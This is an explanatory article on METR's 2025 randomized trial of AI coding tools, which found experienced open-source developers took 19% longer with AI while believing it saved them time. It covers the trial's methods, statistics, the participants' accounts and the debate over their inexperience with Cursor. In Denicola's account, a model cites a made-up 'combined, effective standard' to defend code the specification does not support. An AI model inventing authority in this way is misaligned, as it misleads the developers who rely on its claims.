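# The dispute over METR's 2025 trial of AI tools and developer speed

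## What the trial did, what it found and how it was received

In July 2025 the research nonprofit METR published a randomized controlled trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did real work on their own projects, using AI on some tasks and not on others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time. The dispute since then has been over how widely each finding applies. The results describe the tools of February to June 2025, which later tools have far surpassed.

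### Why METR wanted the measurement

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests the most capable AI models for the risks they pose. Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, founded it (Willison, 2025). METR is interested in programmers' speed because it worries about a feedback loop. Much of AI research is programming, so tools that make programmers faster could help AI companies build better AI sooner, including better tools. METR told the developers it recruited that it wanted to know when this loop might start. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists tracking the loop among the organisation's top priorities and describes the trial's method as a promising early warning.

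An easier way to watch for such a loop is to ask the staff of AI companies how much faster they have become. When METR announced the trial, it said the result had made it more pessimistic about simple surveys of this kind. It later took a softer view, calling surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence when it reported its own survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The same page lists the surveys in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Mythos was a 130-person Slack poll. Because such surveys are already in use, it matters whether people can judge their own speedup.

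### The design

METR recruited developers through its own contacts, Reddit forums and messages to active contributors to popular projects. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey, and 16 ended up in the results. On average, those 16 had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 recorded changes to it. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. They included the main compiler for the Haskell programming language and scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

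Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and code to tidy, and METR asked them to split any task much longer than two hours. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the task was AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. The developers completed 136 AI-allowed tasks and 110 AI-disallowed tasks. Defining the tasks in advance was the main improvement on earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or code submissions, because AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done.

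On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool, or none. On AI-disallowed tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI. METR gave them subscriptions to Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI features, and a short live training. Cursor users can ask a language model questions or turn on agent mode, in which the AI independently searches files, edits them and runs code over several steps. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were at or near the frontier at the time. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, which became the starting point for the best-known objection to the trial.

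A developer who finished a task submitted the code to the project, where another contributor usually reviewed it. The developer then reported the hours of active work before and after the review. The main outcome is therefore self-reported, an apparent weakness in a study that casts doubt on self-reports, but METR could check it against the developers' screen recordings. For tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by video length and 24% by the developers' own times. The developers could evidently track their hours, but they misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI.

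METR paid developers $150 an hour. It preferred this to a bonus per finished task, which might have tempted them to split up their work or lower their standards. Some readers pointed out that hourly pay removes the pressure to hurry. It does so in both conditions, however, so it distorts the comparison only if AI makes it easier to lose focus. That is possible, because the recordings show somewhat more idle time on AI-allowed tasks.

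### From 34% to 19%

The quantity METR set out to estimate is the proportional change in the average time a task takes:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

Positive values indicate a slowdown and negative values a speedup. The plain averages give a slowdown of 34%, well above the headline figure. The coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed ones. A gap of that size is not unusual in a random draw, but it inflates the slowdown in the plain averages.

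Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a log-linear regression:

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{AI} + \delta \cdot \log \hat{T} + \varepsilon$$

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *T̂* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, used as a proxy for difficulty, and *ε* is the variation the other terms don't explain. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so β captures the proportional change in time between two tasks with the same forecast, one with AI allowed and one without. Converting back, *S* equals *e* to the power β, minus 1, so the published 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The adjustment is legitimate because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome cannot have influenced them.

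A rough calculation suggests that most of the correction comes from task difficulty. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the two forecasts leaves a slowdown of about 22%. The last few percentage points of the correction presumably come from the use of logarithms, which give a handful of very long tasks less weight than an average does.

The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of effects plausible given the data, runs from +2% to +39%, as METR (2026) restated it when reporting on a later study. The lower end is barely above zero, so the direction of the effect is much less certain than the headline figure makes it look. Alternative regressions on the same data gave similar estimates. About 12% of the tasks never went through review, and METR filled in an average review time for them. Even lopsided assumptions about those tasks moved the estimate only as low as 14% or as high as 23%.

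### The perception gap

Before the work began, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them a small payment for accuracy. The economists expected a cut of 39% and the machine-learning experts expected 38%. The table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

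| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | A 60-minute task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 71 minutes |

A developer who spent 71 minutes on such a task with AI, and believed that AI had cut the time by 20%, in effect assumed that the task would have taken about 89 minutes without it, when the true figure was 60. The perception gap is the difference between the last two rows, 39 percentage points, which METR later rounded to 40.

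METR measured developers' beliefs about AI's effect on their speed less precisely than it measured their task times. In an exit survey, each developer gave a single multiplier for all the tasks together, based on their memory of a month or two of work. METR held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after the last task. But developers would have to misremember very badly to report a 20% time saving after feeling slowed down, and the forecasts made beforehand erred in the same direction.

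The developers' forecasts tracked the actual times reasonably well, with correlations of about 0.6 in both conditions. They badly misjudged AI's overall effect but had some sense of which tasks suited it, since there was no slowdown on the tasks where they expected it to save a third of the time or more.

### Why the developers may have slowed down

Developers did not have to use AI on tasks where it was allowed. Any who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it, and AI should then have caused no slowdown. The perception gap could explain why they continued, since people who think a tool is helping keep using it. This over-optimism is the first of five causes that Becker and colleagues thought likely.

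Two more causes concern the setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar, where they had little to learn from a model. The projects were also large and complex, which developers said made the AI perform worse. The fourth cause is the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions Cursor generated, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. The last is tacit knowledge that the developers had and the model lacked, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay for the sake of old data.

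In the recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it.

The revised paper of July 25, 2025 sorts 21 possible causes of the slowdown, one more than the first version, into five likely, ten unclear and six unlikely. One unclear cause is that developers may have traded speed for ease. Some said that working with AI felt like less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Another is that they may have done more within each task. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but the difference was not statistically significant, and developers who said their tasks had grown showed less slowdown than the others. The unlikely causes include the use of outdated models and cheating, which METR found in 3 of 54 recordings of AI-disallowed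 tasks. This evidence is suggestive at best, as METR warned, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves very little data in each.

In August 2025 METR gave 18 of the trial's tasks to an AI agent working without human help, a test described in its *Research Update* (2025). The tasks had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic setup, wrote code that passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time, without being able to see those tests. METR manually reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. Even the four that passed the maintainers' tests included too few tests of their own, and most also lacked proper documentation or broke formatting rules.

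This partly reconciles the slowdown with models' high scores on coding benchmarks, which mostly check whether code passes tests, but it does not explain the slowdown by itself. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one of these submissions, and 26 minutes for one that had passed the tests. Both are well under 1.3 hours, so by these estimates the agent still saved time. But the estimates leave out prompting, waiting and deciding whether to trust the code, and the METR staff who made them could compare the code with the finished human solution, which a developer at work does not have. The results may also differ for other tasks, because METR picked tasks that came with tests, and these may be unusually well specified.

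### What METR claimed, and how it chose the headline

Becker and colleagues list in the paper several things that the trial does not show. It does not provide evidence that AI fails to speed up most software developers, or people in other fields, and it does not show that these 16 developers were slower on every task. It also does not rule out that future models will help in this setting, that better ways of using existing models would already have helped, or that people with far more practice would see a speedup. The paper adds that substantial gains on small new projects, or in unfamiliar code, would be consistent with the data.

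METR knew that most people would see only one chart from the trial. In an account of how it presented the results, METR explained that it had considered two titles for that chart, one based on "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and the other on "AI Slows Down Developers". The evidence for the first was stronger, since even the favourable end of the confidence interval is far from what the developers believed, and METR expected the overestimate to apply in more settings. It chose the second because the slowdown was a real measured effect, was hard to square with METR's own earlier work on how long a task AI agents can complete, and playing it down would have meant trusting METR's views about AI over its data. That is a respectable reason, but it meant that the headline rested on the weaker of the two findings, and much of the later dispute has been about that finding.

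### First reactions

Software engineers praised the trial's design. Goedecke, a GitHub engineer, wrote in his blog post *METR's AI productivity study is really good* that he liked its use of current models, real tasks and very large codebases. He found the developers' familiarity with their code the most convincing of METR's explanations. He also offered his own, that nearly all the publicly named projects were libraries or compilers, where code must meet a higher standard than in, say, a start-up's prototype dashboard. He suspected that working with AI feels fast because it takes less concentration.

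In *Not So Fast*, Newman (2025) answered the obvious objections to the trial. If the developers had worked extra hard without AI to outdo it, the effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and it did not. Making little use of AI when it was allowed might explain the lack of a benefit, but not a loss. Developers might also have abandoned AI-disallowed tasks that proved tedious, but only 13 assigned tasks went unfinished in this way, split almost evenly between the conditions. Newman, a co-founder of Google Docs, was not a detached reviewer, since he is thanked in the trial paper for close review and support throughout the project, but his arguments hold up against the published data. He concluded that strong feedback loops in AI progress might be further off than people expected.

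For the forecaster Peter Wildeford, the biggest lesson was that self-reports of productivity probably cannot be trusted, which he said was a common finding in productivity research. In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, Marcus (2025), a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the study shocking because coding had been generative AI's strongest use.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong drew conclusions for the whole economy. They argued that coding is about as clean and data-rich as any field AI will be applied to, so if the tools don't easily help there, every other field will need its own long period of trial and error. That may be right, but the trial has no data on other fields, and it tested the tools in a setting that was unusually hard even for software. Another commenter could not reconcile a general slowdown with the gains on their own team, and METR's side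 replied that it had not claimed a general slowdown.

Eric Raymond, a veteran of the open-source movement, said the study looked "completely ridiculous" to him. He attributed the result to language models being much better at starting new code than at fixing large existing codebases, which is close to what METR itself had said.

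## What developers in the trial said about it

The trial paper thanks 13 participants by name, and at least four of them have since described the work in public: Domenic Denicola, Philipp Burckhardt, Ruben Bloom and Quentin Anthony. All four take the slowdown seriously, although working with AI had felt fast to most of them. Their accounts give some detail about where the extra time went, which the measured average can't explain.

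### Denicola and the browser code

Denicola has run jsdom since 2012 and was its only active maintainer at the time of the trial. The project reproduces much of a web browser in about a million lines of JavaScript, and programmers use it mainly for automated testing. Much of the work is turning web specifications, the documents that define how browsers must behave, into code. Denicola worked on Google's Chrome team and did his trial tasks on weekends in March and April 2025. He listed 19 work items, 9 with AI allowed and 10 with it disallowed, and spent 31.25 recorded hours on them. Becker and colleagues count 17 tasks for jsdom, 8 with AI and 9 without, and neither they nor Denicola explain the difference.

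Two of the AI-allowed tasks went far over his estimates. A performance problem he expected to solve in 30 minutes took 4 hours and 7 minutes, and a batch of tests he expected to write in an hour took 4 hours and 20 minutes. Together they took more than a quarter of his recorded time.

He mostly worked in Cursor's agent mode and was most surprised by how badly its output matched the style of the existing code. When he had it write many similar tests, it left out the link to the bug that each test covered, despite plenty of examples in neighbouring folders. It also tested situations it had made up instead of the one a user had reported. He wrote that these problems wouldn't matter much in a throwaway project but did in a large old one, so he had to keep checking the output and rewriting his instructions. Eventually he would get three or four good tests in a row, but then the agent would go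 wrong in some bizarre way and he would have to restart the session.

Denicola was also surprised by how poorly the models implemented web specifications, which are already close to computer code. They seemed to write from memory of older versions instead of translating the text they were given. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numbered constant for a newer feature of CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Older CSS rules have such constants, but the specification doesn't define one for this feature. When Denicola objected, the model's replies cited a "combined, effective standard" that supposedly included the constant.

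One developer said that on the tasks where AI was not allowed, he started the recording and coded without distraction in a project he knew well. Looking back through his notes, he was not surprised that AI had slowed him down even though it had seemed to help. Getting an agent to do a repetitive job with as little intervention as possible felt like a game to him. He found it more fun than typing near-identical code, but he didn't think it was faster.

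Denicola wondered whether METR had been unlucky with tasks like his two overruns. He decided against that explanation because he had misjudged tasks in both directions, with and without AI. Without AI, a bug fix he expected to take 20 minutes took 6, and another task he expected to take 60 minutes took 90. He trusted the statistics of the whole trial more than guesses about how a different random assignment of tasks might have turned out.

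A rough calculation supports him. On the logarithmic scale of METR's regression, one task that takes eight times its forecast raises the typical time for a group of nine tasks by about 26%, which can decide a single developer's result. The same overrun raises the typical time for all 136 AI-allowed tasks, across the 16 developers, by less than 2%.

Denicola has since changed his view of the tools, but not of the trial. In a later essay, he described spending three weeks using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to replace the part of jsdom that loads files and other resources. The work closed five difficult issues, one of them open since 2016. He thought agents of that generation, which used models such as Claude Opus 4.5, probably sped up experienced developers on large projects.

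Denicola's new worry was that AI tools make unimportant work too enjoyable. The issue from 2016 had received only six votes from users since then. A team might clear its backlog of minor bugs without shipping its main product any sooner. The trial could not have detected this effect, because the list of tasks was final before METR decided which ones allowed AI. Some other developers have since told METR that using agents changed the kinds of tasks they attempted.

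### Burckhardt and the watched agent

Burckhardt was already enthusiastic about AI tools before the trial and had used them daily for three years. His project, stdlib, is a library for numerical and scientific computing in JavaScript. He and a colleague, Muhammad Haris, completed 39 of the trial's 246 tasks between them. Burckhardt wrote in *Using AI in the development of stdlib* (2025) that he was one of the developers who estimated a speedup of 20% to 30% in the exit interview. A week after METR published, he conceded that AI might have helped him less than he had thought, or even hindered him.

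His experience of Cursor was better than Denicola's. The agent impressed him by following the project's conventions, which Denicola had found it very bad at, and it saved him from looking up the syntax of a command-line tool he rarely used. It wrote one automatic style-checking rule almost completely on the first attempt. On another it made no progress, and he kept prompting it when he should have thrown the code away. He also admitted he may have been overeager to use AI wherever the trial allowed it, partly because he wanted to learn Cursor.

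Burckhardt attributed the perception gap to memory. Developers vividly remember watching an agent build a working tool in seconds, but forget the short stretches of time they spend correcting its subtle mistakes. He also thought agents do the first 80% of a task easily and leave the hardest part, such as unusual cases and unwritten conventions, to the developer. That part requires a detailed mental picture of the code, which developers normally build while writing the first 80% themselves.

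He listed several ways the trial might have been unfair and argued that some of them should have favoured AI. Developers might have proposed tasks that suited an agent, or used AI more to please the researchers. Proposing such tasks would have helped AI, but the second argument fails because using AI more saves time only if AI speeds up the work. In the trial, developers who said they had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible slowed down somewhat more than those who used it normally, though METR found no clear effect.

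Burckhardt's statistical argument is better. He wrote that if AI cut task times by 40%, a result so far in the other direction would be astronomically unlikely. The published confidence interval implies a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale. The measured effect is therefore more than eight standard errors from a 40% cut, about five from the 20% cut that developers believed in, and only about two from no effect. Burckhardt concluded that the slowdown was real within the experiment, but that it was an open question how far it applied elsewhere.

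Burckhardt's main complaint was about how the trial made people work. Developers recorded their screens and tracked their time on a single task, so they watched the agent instead of turning to something else. Burckhardt called this "supervision mode". While the agent made no progress on his style rule, he was stuck too. He later moved to Claude Code, where he could describe a task, leave the agent to work and review the code when it was done. Denicola similarly said he would now write detailed instructions for all nine of his AI-allowed tasks and run them at the same time, so that a stuck agent would not hold him up.

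The rules were looser than this complaint suggests. Becker and colleagues let developers work on several tasks at a time and told them to count only their own active time, so the time an agent ran while its user was in a meeting should not have counted. But the recordings probably discouraged multitasking. Denicola said they kept him from switching to other things, because someone was always watching.

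Developers also spent little of their time waiting for output, about 4% in 44 labelled recordings of AI-allowed tasks. They spent another 9% reviewing and cleaning it up. Removing all the waiting would shrink the 19% slowdown to about 14% (1.19 × 0.96 ≈ 1.14). Removing the reviewing as well would cut it to about 4%, but someone still has to review what a background agent produces. The true share of waiting may have been higher, because METR labelled the shorter recordings first. Even so, having to watch the AI work probably explains only part of the slowdown.

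The complaint is stronger as a point about what the trial measured. A developer with nine agents running might finish more in a day even if each task took more attention than before, and the trial was not designed to measure that. But hardly anyone worked this way at the time. Claude Code appeared as a preview in late February 2025, and developers did most of the trial's tasks in February and March, before OpenAI's Codex agent or Google's Jules existed. In its next study, after such tools had spread, METR judged the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Some participants said they had trouble reporting time on a task when they did unrelated work while the agent ran.

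### Bloom and the tasks held back

Bloom works on the code behind LessWrong. He wrote that before the trial he had often wasted the time AI saved him. He would look at Facebook or X while a prompt was running and stay there long after the answer was ready. He was more conscientious during the trial. He had also lost time repeatedly correcting the same small breaches of the project's conventions, which he could have prevented by writing stored instructions.

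He also said that the tasks he gave METR were not a fair sample of his work. He left out important or daunting tasks because he did not want to risk being randomly assigned to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended pieces of new work, because neatly defined tasks seemed to suit a study better. He suspected that AI might have helped more with the open-ended work.

This means the trial may have missed the work on which AI would have helped Bloom most. It doesn't bias the comparison among the tasks he did submit, because the coin flip that decided whether he could use AI came afterwards. Burckhardt had raised the opposite possibility, that developers picked tasks that suited AI. Bloom's account deserves more weight because he was describing his own choices, while Burckhardt was speculating about other people's.

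A commenter told Bloom that he seemed to be searching for reasons to dismiss the study. The commenter argued that the study showed participants' memories of being sped up were wrong, so this was one of the worst times to look for such reasons. Bloom replied that he found the slowdown quite plausible for the selected tasks and the models of early 2025. The result had surprised him and made him less confident in his own sense of speed. He objected to how broadly people would apply it. He thought the models had improved so much since February that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

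The commenter had a point about the feeling of speed, which the trial gives good reason to distrust. But nothing in the trial suggests that developers misremember which tasks they kept off a list.

Bloom later got his own figures from METR. They ranged from 200% slower to 40% faster, so AI might have tripled his time on a task or cut it by two-fifths. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is a slowdown of about a third. The commenter had called Bloom's memory "unambiguously wrong". Bloom doubted that such a range showed this, and he was right, because the range is consistent with both his memory and the trial's average.

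### Anthony and the tempting button

Anthony was a PhD student who trained AI models, and he did his tasks on GPT-NeoX, a codebase for training language models. The software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reported in *Cursor makes developers less effective?* that AI made him 38% faster. He told Engineering Enablement, a newsletter about developer productivity, that he had expected the other participants to show gains too and was shocked by the average slowdown in the draft paper. He considered the trial representative of his daily work, in which he worked on the same code and used AI about as much.

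He did not think the others were poor developers. He had read their public tasks and found them solid. In comments that The Pragmatic Engineer reprinted, he said people treat a language model as a magic bullet. He compared it to a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything. People keep pressing it because that is much more pleasant than working through a bug by hand, and after half an hour of failed attempts they are reluctant to accept that the time was wasted. When the AI finally solves the problem, they remember how enjoyable that was and forget how long it took.

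Anthony said distraction was another cause, because people spend 30 minutes scrolling through social media while they wait for an answer that takes 30 seconds. He tried to use the wait for related work or a quick email. He also gave the models only tasks he knew they could handle, such as writing tests or explaining unfamiliar code. He did not use them for low-level graphics chip code, a large part of his job, because he thought they were all terrible at it. He advised developers to write a function by hand if a model had not produced a working one in about ten minutes.

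This is sensible advice, but Anthony's result is weak evidence for it. He completed only ten tasks, five in each condition. If one developer's task times vary as much as those in the whole trial, an estimate from ten tasks has a standard error of about 0.39, roughly five times that of the full trial. His measured 38% reduction in time is then compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 70% less time to a third more, a range that includes the group's 19% slowdown.

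The same assumption can be used to check the spread across developers. Becker and colleagues estimated a slowdown for 12 of the 16 (75%). If AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, chance alone would have made about 11 look slower and 5 look faster, and at least one result as good as Anthony's would have been about as likely as not. Some developers may really have used AI better than others, but the trial had too few tasks per person to identify them.

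### What the accounts add

All four men described losing time waiting for the AI's output, fixing it or drifting off to something else, but they explained the problem differently. Denicola blamed unreliable agents in a large codebase with strict conventions, and Burckhardt blamed having to watch the agents. Anthony thought people gave the models the wrong tasks, while Bloom stressed his own habits and the weakness of the early models. These explanations are compatible, and the trial's records contain some evidence for several of them. For example, another participant told METR he had wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he deleted the changes and did the work himself.

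These accounts can't show how common any of this was, because only four developers chose to speak and the other 12 may have had different experiences. All four gave their main accounts after the result came out, when it was easier to tell a story about wasted time. Denicola's account is the least vulnerable to this problem because he wrote a report on each task during the trial. None of the four could observe how long the same task would have taken in the other condition.

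The accounts are most useful on matters the developers could observe directly, such as what the agent got wrong, which tasks they held back and what they did while waiting. Denicola and Burckhardt were learning Cursor's agent mode during the trial, and both doubted that their inexperience with it had mattered much.

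## The objection that the developers did not know the tool

The best-known objection to the trial is that most of the developers were still learning Cursor while METR timed them. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, made the strongest version of this objection, calling METR's analysis "wildly misleading". Only 7 of the 16 developers had used Cursor before. METR grouped them by experience, in ranges such as 1 to 10 hours and 10 to 30 hours, but reported only one developer with more than 50 hours, which Shear counted as about a week of use. That developer got faster with AI. Shear thought the tools take far longer than a week to learn, and that METR's narrow ranges hid how inexperienced the group was. He concluded that people who have hardly used AI tools lose time while learning them, and that the trial gives almost no information about anyone else.

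Willison (2025), a software engineer and widely read blogger, made a milder argument. He thought that getting a large benefit from AI tools takes much more learning than most people expect, so developers who add them to an established routine slow down at first. He later agreed with Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, that picking out a single cause was a poor way to read the study. He still picked one, but he chose the developers' deep knowledge of their own code rather than their inexperience with Cursor.

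Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was "somewhat convinced" by Shear. He agreed that practice with chatbots doesn't carry over neatly to an AI code editor, and he wanted the trial repeated with people who had worked full time with such tools for weeks. But he also argued that if there was so much to learn, the developers should have improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and they had not. He considered the question unresolved.

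Some of the figures changed as people repeated them. The Pragmatic Engineer reported that 44% of the developers had never used Cursor, but 44% is the share who had. It also named the experienced developer as Quentin Anthony and gave his speedup as 38%, while Shear gave the experienced developer's speedup as 20%. The trial paper's original estimate was about 25%, and the paper does not name the developer. The 38% is Anthony's result on his own tasks, and the paper does not connect it to the 50-hour group.

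### Experience with chatbots and experience with Cursor

David Rein, another of the paper's authors, answered Shear with figures on the developers' experience with language models in general. Seven had used them for more than 100 hours, seven for 10 to 100 hours and two for 1 to 10 hours. About three already used Cursor as their main editor. Rein thought "moderate AI experience" was a fair description of the group.

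Shear was therefore wrong that the developers had almost never used AI tools, but he replied that using Cursor well is a different skill from talking to ChatGPT while programming, and that conflating the two invalidated the headline result. METR expected much more of the skill to carry over. Rush gave some reasons on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as narush (2025). Before METR had a result, he wrote, most outside reviewers' only worry about experience was whether the developers could write prompts, which people then considered the main skill. Cursor also had a reputation for being easy to learn for users of Visual Studio Code, the popular editor it is based on.

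The editor itself probably didn't cause the slowdown. An unfamiliar editor could slow people down even if its AI features helped, but developers who used similar editors in both conditions still had a slowdown of 24%.

It is harder to check whether the developers had learned to work with the AI. METR trained them during part of a 30-minute call and considered them trained once they could ask the agent for a change, accept it and undo it. It later emailed some of them tips, such as reminders to point the agent to the relevant files. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) argues that the call covered the mechanics of Cursor but not harder skills, such as dividing a task so that an agent can contribute or noticing early that its output is going wrong.

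By the end, 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor. Those ratings deserve little trust, because the developers also misjudged their own speed in the trial. METR's researchers watched recordings and thought the developers used Cursor about as well as the researchers did. That is better evidence, although it depends on how skilled the researchers were. It also fits what Denicola and Burckhardt thought about their own inexperience.

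### Signs of learning during the trial

Becker and colleagues found that developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not. If unfamiliarity with the tool had caused the slowdown, the developers with prior experience should have done better.

This is evidence against the objection, but weaker than it seems. If the earlier users had no slowdown, the newcomers accounted for the whole average, and both groups did tasks in proportion to their numbers, the newcomers would have taken about 36% longer with AI. The gap between the groups would then be about 0.31 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of about 0.16, twice that of the overall effect. A measured gap near zero is therefore about two standard errors from the gap expected if the objection were right, which makes the objection unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

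Rein's other evidence was that the slowdown hardly changed when METR left out up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks. If the developers had only lacked basic skills, they should have improved by then. But by the paper's counts, dropping the first four leaves only 75 of the 136 AI-allowed tasks, and dropping the first eight leaves 29, from nine developers. If the slowdown on those 29 was still about 19%, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a speedup of just under 10% to a slowdown of just over 50%. The check makes it unlikely that a little practice produced a large speedup, but it could easily have missed a small improvement.

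METR also sorted the tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor by then, both before and during the trial. The slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours. But developers spent only about 20 hours each on work where AI was allowed, so those new to Cursor probably did few of the tasks in the 30-to-50-hour range. The comparison is therefore mostly between different people and is weak evidence of how any one of them improved.

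A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter noticed that people were using "steep learning curve" in two senses. It can mean that users improve quickly, which the trial should have detected. It can also mean that improving is hard, like cycling up a steep hill, which seems to be what Shear meant. In that sense, his argument is consistent with the flat results only if beginners need more than 50 hours to learn the tool and make little visible progress before then.

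Another reader suggested that learning to use agents well largely means preparing the project for them, for example by writing down its conventions, and that developers had little reason to do this while METR timed individual tasks. Bloom's account supports this, since he thought stored instructions would have saved him from repeating many corrections. But if this is why nobody improved, more hours of the same kind of work would not have helped.

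### The second experienced developer

Shear's most direct evidence was the developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. Becker and colleagues had pointed out this case themselves and thought it plausible that highly experienced Cursor users would see a speedup, but they warned that they had too little data for a strong conclusion.

According to a footnote in the revised paper, a second developer told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial and had underreported it. This developer was slower with AI. Including them reduces the estimated speedup on tasks done after more than 50 hours of use from about 25% to roughly zero.

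The only two developers known to have passed 50 hours with the tool therefore got opposite results. This does not show that experience makes no difference, because if the two did a typical number of tasks, the 95% confidence interval around zero would run from about a 35% speedup to a 55% slowdown. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* correctly concludes that the data can't settle what happens beyond 50 hours. But Shear had cited the experienced developer as confirmation of his argument, and the correction removes that support.

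But his side can also use the correction to argue that if a developer can leave out 100 hours, perhaps none of the data on experience can be trusted. This is a fair criticism of every comparison by hours, because METR relied on the developers' memories and its exit survey offered ranges as wide as 10 to 100 hours. METR also got an earlier count wrong when it told the expert forecasters that 25% of the developers had used Cursor. The true figure was 44%.

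But the criticism doesn't affect the 19% slowdown, because METR's regression doesn't use the developers' experience. The criticism weakens Shear's case at least as much as METR's, because his claim that nearly all the developers were beginners came from the same reports. Both known errors made the group look less experienced than it was.

### Earlier studies and the forecasters

Rush pointed out that some earlier studies had found speedups with developers who had no more experience of their tools than METR's did. If so, inexperience alone can't explain why METR's result was different. But the tasks were often different. In one earlier experiment that the trial paper cites, developers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript and had a 56% speedup with AI. A commenter suggested to Rush that a model can do easy work like this even with a poor prompt, while on a complex task in a large codebase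 the result depends on the quality of the prompt. If that's right, inexperience would do more harm in METR's setting than in the earlier ones, so it may still have contributed to the slowdown.

Rush also noted that the expert forecasters knew about the developers' experience and still predicted a large speedup. Because they had the preliminary figure of 25%, they even underestimated how many of the developers had used Cursor. Their prediction makes it hard to argue that a slowdown among beginners was obvious all along. But it is weak evidence about the learning curve, because the forecasters were badly wrong about the result, and they may have been wrong partly because they underestimated how long the tools take to learn.

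### Why developers kept using the AI

Inexperience can explain why the AI helped so little, but not why developers kept using it when they could have stopped. They worked without it in only about 16% of the labelled recordings of AI-allowed tasks. Rush conceded that the trial may have encouraged them to use AI more than they otherwise would have.

Shear's side could answer that part of the skill is knowing when not to use the tool, as in Anthony's advice to give up on a function after about ten minutes. But people learn this by noticing when the tool isn't helping, and the perception gap suggests that the developers often didn't notice. They may therefore have learned little from practice, which would also explain why the first 50 hours of use made no clear difference.

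The trial's data count against the claim that a few dozen more hours with Cursor would have removed the slowdown, but they can't show whether hundreds of hours would have reversed it. Rush accepted that some skills may come only after that much use, and said the study "doesn't really speak to this".

Recruiting experts would not fully solve the problem, because people who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at programming without it. Both Rush and the trial paper raise this possibility. Suppose a developer takes 71 minutes on a task with AI and 60 without it, roughly the trial's average slowdown. If lack of practice raised their unaided time to 80 minutes, the slowdown would become an 11% speedup, even though they worked no faster with AI than before. METR invited developers from the trial to join its next study in late 2025. By then they had had months to practise with AI, but the tools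 had also improved, so METR could not credit a better result to practice alone.

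## Too few developers, self-chosen tasks and the follow-up study

The trial's 16 developers would be a small sample even if all of them had mastered Cursor. They completed 246 tasks, but tasks by one person on one project have a lot in common, so they provide less information about developers in general than tasks from 246 people would. The tasks were also divided very unevenly, with one developer completing 28, another completing two, and six completing more than half of the total.

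### What 16 developers can establish

A developer who is slow at everything does little to distort the comparison, because all the developers worked in both conditions and a slow one lengthens both averages. METR's regression also adjusts each task for the developer's own forecast, and Becker and colleagues found that after this adjustment, who did the task explains very little of the remaining variation in time. But if AI slows some developers a lot and speeds up others, the average effect depends on which 16 took part.

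The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which means treating each developer's tasks as a group when calculating the uncertainty. METR's headline interval doesn't do this. Becker and colleagues argued that clustering isn't necessarily right here, because the trial randomized tasks rather than developers and the developers were not a random sample of any larger population. They accepted that clustering would be appropriate for anyone willing to treat the developers as a random sample. When they tried it, the interval hardly changed. Their bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws developers and then tasks within each developer to see how far the estimate moves, gave a somewhat wider interval.

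On the logarithmic scale, the trial's published interval runs from 0.020 to 0.329, so an interval only 13% wider would include zero, meaning no effect. Fairly ordinary differences between developers could widen it that much. By a rough calculation, it would be enough if individual developers' true effects typically lay about 15% above or below the average.

The strictest test counts each developer once, regardless of how many tasks they did. METR estimated that AI slowed 12 of the 16 developers. If AI made no difference and each developer was equally likely to appear slower or faster, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time. The result suggests a slowdown but misses the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

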